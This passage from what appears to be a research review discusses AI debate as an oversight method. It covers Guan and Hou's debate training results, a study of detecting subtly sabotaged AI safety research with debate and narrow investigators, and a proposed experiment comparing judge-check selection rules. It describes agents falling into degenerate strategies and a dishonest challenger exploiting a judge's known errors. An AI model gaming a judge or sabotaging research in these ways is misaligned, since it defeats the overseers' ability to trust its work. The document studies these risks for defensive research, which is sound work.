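Neither debater learned much. The challenger's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its Brier score fluctuated from round to round. In a sample debate, it gave probabilities near 50% at every level even though it had the passage. Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25 and doesn't require reading the passage. The defender's average reward stayed mostly below zero, and its behaviour barely changed from the original model's.

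The arguments were also poor. In the sample debate, the first subclaim did not capture the claim it was supposed to support, and the next had little to do with the first. Checking such a subclaim provides almost no evidence about the top-level answer. It also makes the rewards noisy, so the challenger learns little and the defender gets no useful signal about where the challenger is wrong.

Guan and Hou conclude that incentives that work in theory may not produce behaviour that models can learn by ordinary training. They call the failure structural rather than a matter of scale, but say it doesn't refute the protocol. They also tried models with three and eight billion parameters and got no better results, though the largest model ran for only 120 rounds, which took four days.

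The evidence points more strongly to a problem with the training than with the protocol. Guan and Hou write in their abstract that the agents settled into degenerate strategies, some of which exploited the challenger's weaknesses. But the defender barely changed during training, so it is very unlikely to have learned a new way to exploit weaknesses. Google DeepMind's results also show that training against an opponent can work when the model is strong and the debate is simple.

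Guan and Hou's experiment also changed how the challenger is scored. In the theory, the challenger loses whatever the defender gains, but in the experiment it learned from a separate score based on other models' verdicts. Those verdicts would not be available for claims too hard for any model to judge. The theory also requires an agreed aggregation rule and stable splits, and subclaims that drift off the subject meet neither requirement.

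Guan and Hou planted no hidden flaws and kept the argument trees shallow, so they did not test the problem the protocol was designed to solve. They recommend first making the judge's verdicts reliable, then collecting coherent subclaims and training the challenger on those, then training both debaters together, and leaving obfuscated arguments until last. With this order, a failure at any stage would show which part had gone wrong.

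### Many narrow searches

Researchers can have one critic look for any fault, or give each of many models one kind of fault to look for. *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*, a research note by Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026), tests both approaches on AI safety research projects, some genuine and others containing subtle sabotage that people find hard to recognise.

The measure of success was AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen sabotaged project a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing scores 0.5, and ranking every pair correctly scores 1.

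Debate gave little or no gain over a single judge. When many models worked in parallel, each investigating one form of sabotage, the score rose by about 0.09, equivalent to ranking nine more pairs correctly out of every 100. That difference was within the noise and the work is unfinished, so it is too early to say that narrow searches are better.

### A direct comparison of the rules

None of these experiments compares selection rules, and nobody seems to have published one that does. Guan and Hou came close by describing a second version of their debate, with the same depth and computing budget, in which a challenger picks the subclaim, but they give no results for it.

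The simplest comparison would keep the arguments, the models and the number of checks by the judge the same, and change only the rule for choosing what to check. Researchers would write the argument trees in advance and plant a known number of errors. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues) contains flawed solutions with the errors marked, made for research on debate and similar methods.

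Two types of argument would be enough to begin with. The first would be 64-step chains, half of the chains correct and half containing a single error. The second would be conclusions that rest on 66 of 99 studies, where none, one or 17 of the 66 are bad. The conclusion fails with 17 bad studies but is still true with one, so the cases with one would show whether a rule punishes harmless mistakes. The chains alone couldn't test the rule about cruxes, because every step in a chain is a crux.

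The judge would get ten checks per argument under every rule. Each rule also needs a way to turn the results into a verdict, which is awkward for prover-estimator debate because a defender of a wrong answer can win most of its bets. The researchers could give every argument a score, such as the number of failed checks or the defender's average reward. They would use a separate set of practice arguments to choose a cut-off for each rule, so that each rejects about 5% of true conclusions. They could then compare how many false conclusions each rule rejects.

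The researchers should also vary what the challenger knows. In some debates, they would tell it where the error is, and in others only that there is one. In the chain, an informed challenger should lead the judge to the error every time. Ten random draws would find it only 15% of the time, and an uninformed challenger that picked ten different steps would find it 16% of the time. If a trained challenger did much better than this without being told where the error is, it would have some ability to find the flaw.

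The same experiment could measure how easily a dishonest challenger defeats a true argument. Before the debates, the judge would rule on each step separately, which would reveal which correct steps it rejects. The researchers would then include some of these steps in the sound chains. If a chain contains one, ten random draws have a 15% chance of selecting it, but a challenger who has learned the judge's weaknesses could choose it directly.

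Testing each rule on the same 400 false arguments would be enough to distinguish a rule that catches 50% of them from one that catches 60%. Even if the analysis ignored that the rules faced the same arguments, that difference would be nearly three times the standard error, so it would be unlikely to arise by chance.

A real defender can hide its errors where a particular rule is least likely to expose them, but fixing the arguments in advance removes this advantage. A second round could restore it by telling the defender which rule the judge will use and then having it place a set number of errors.
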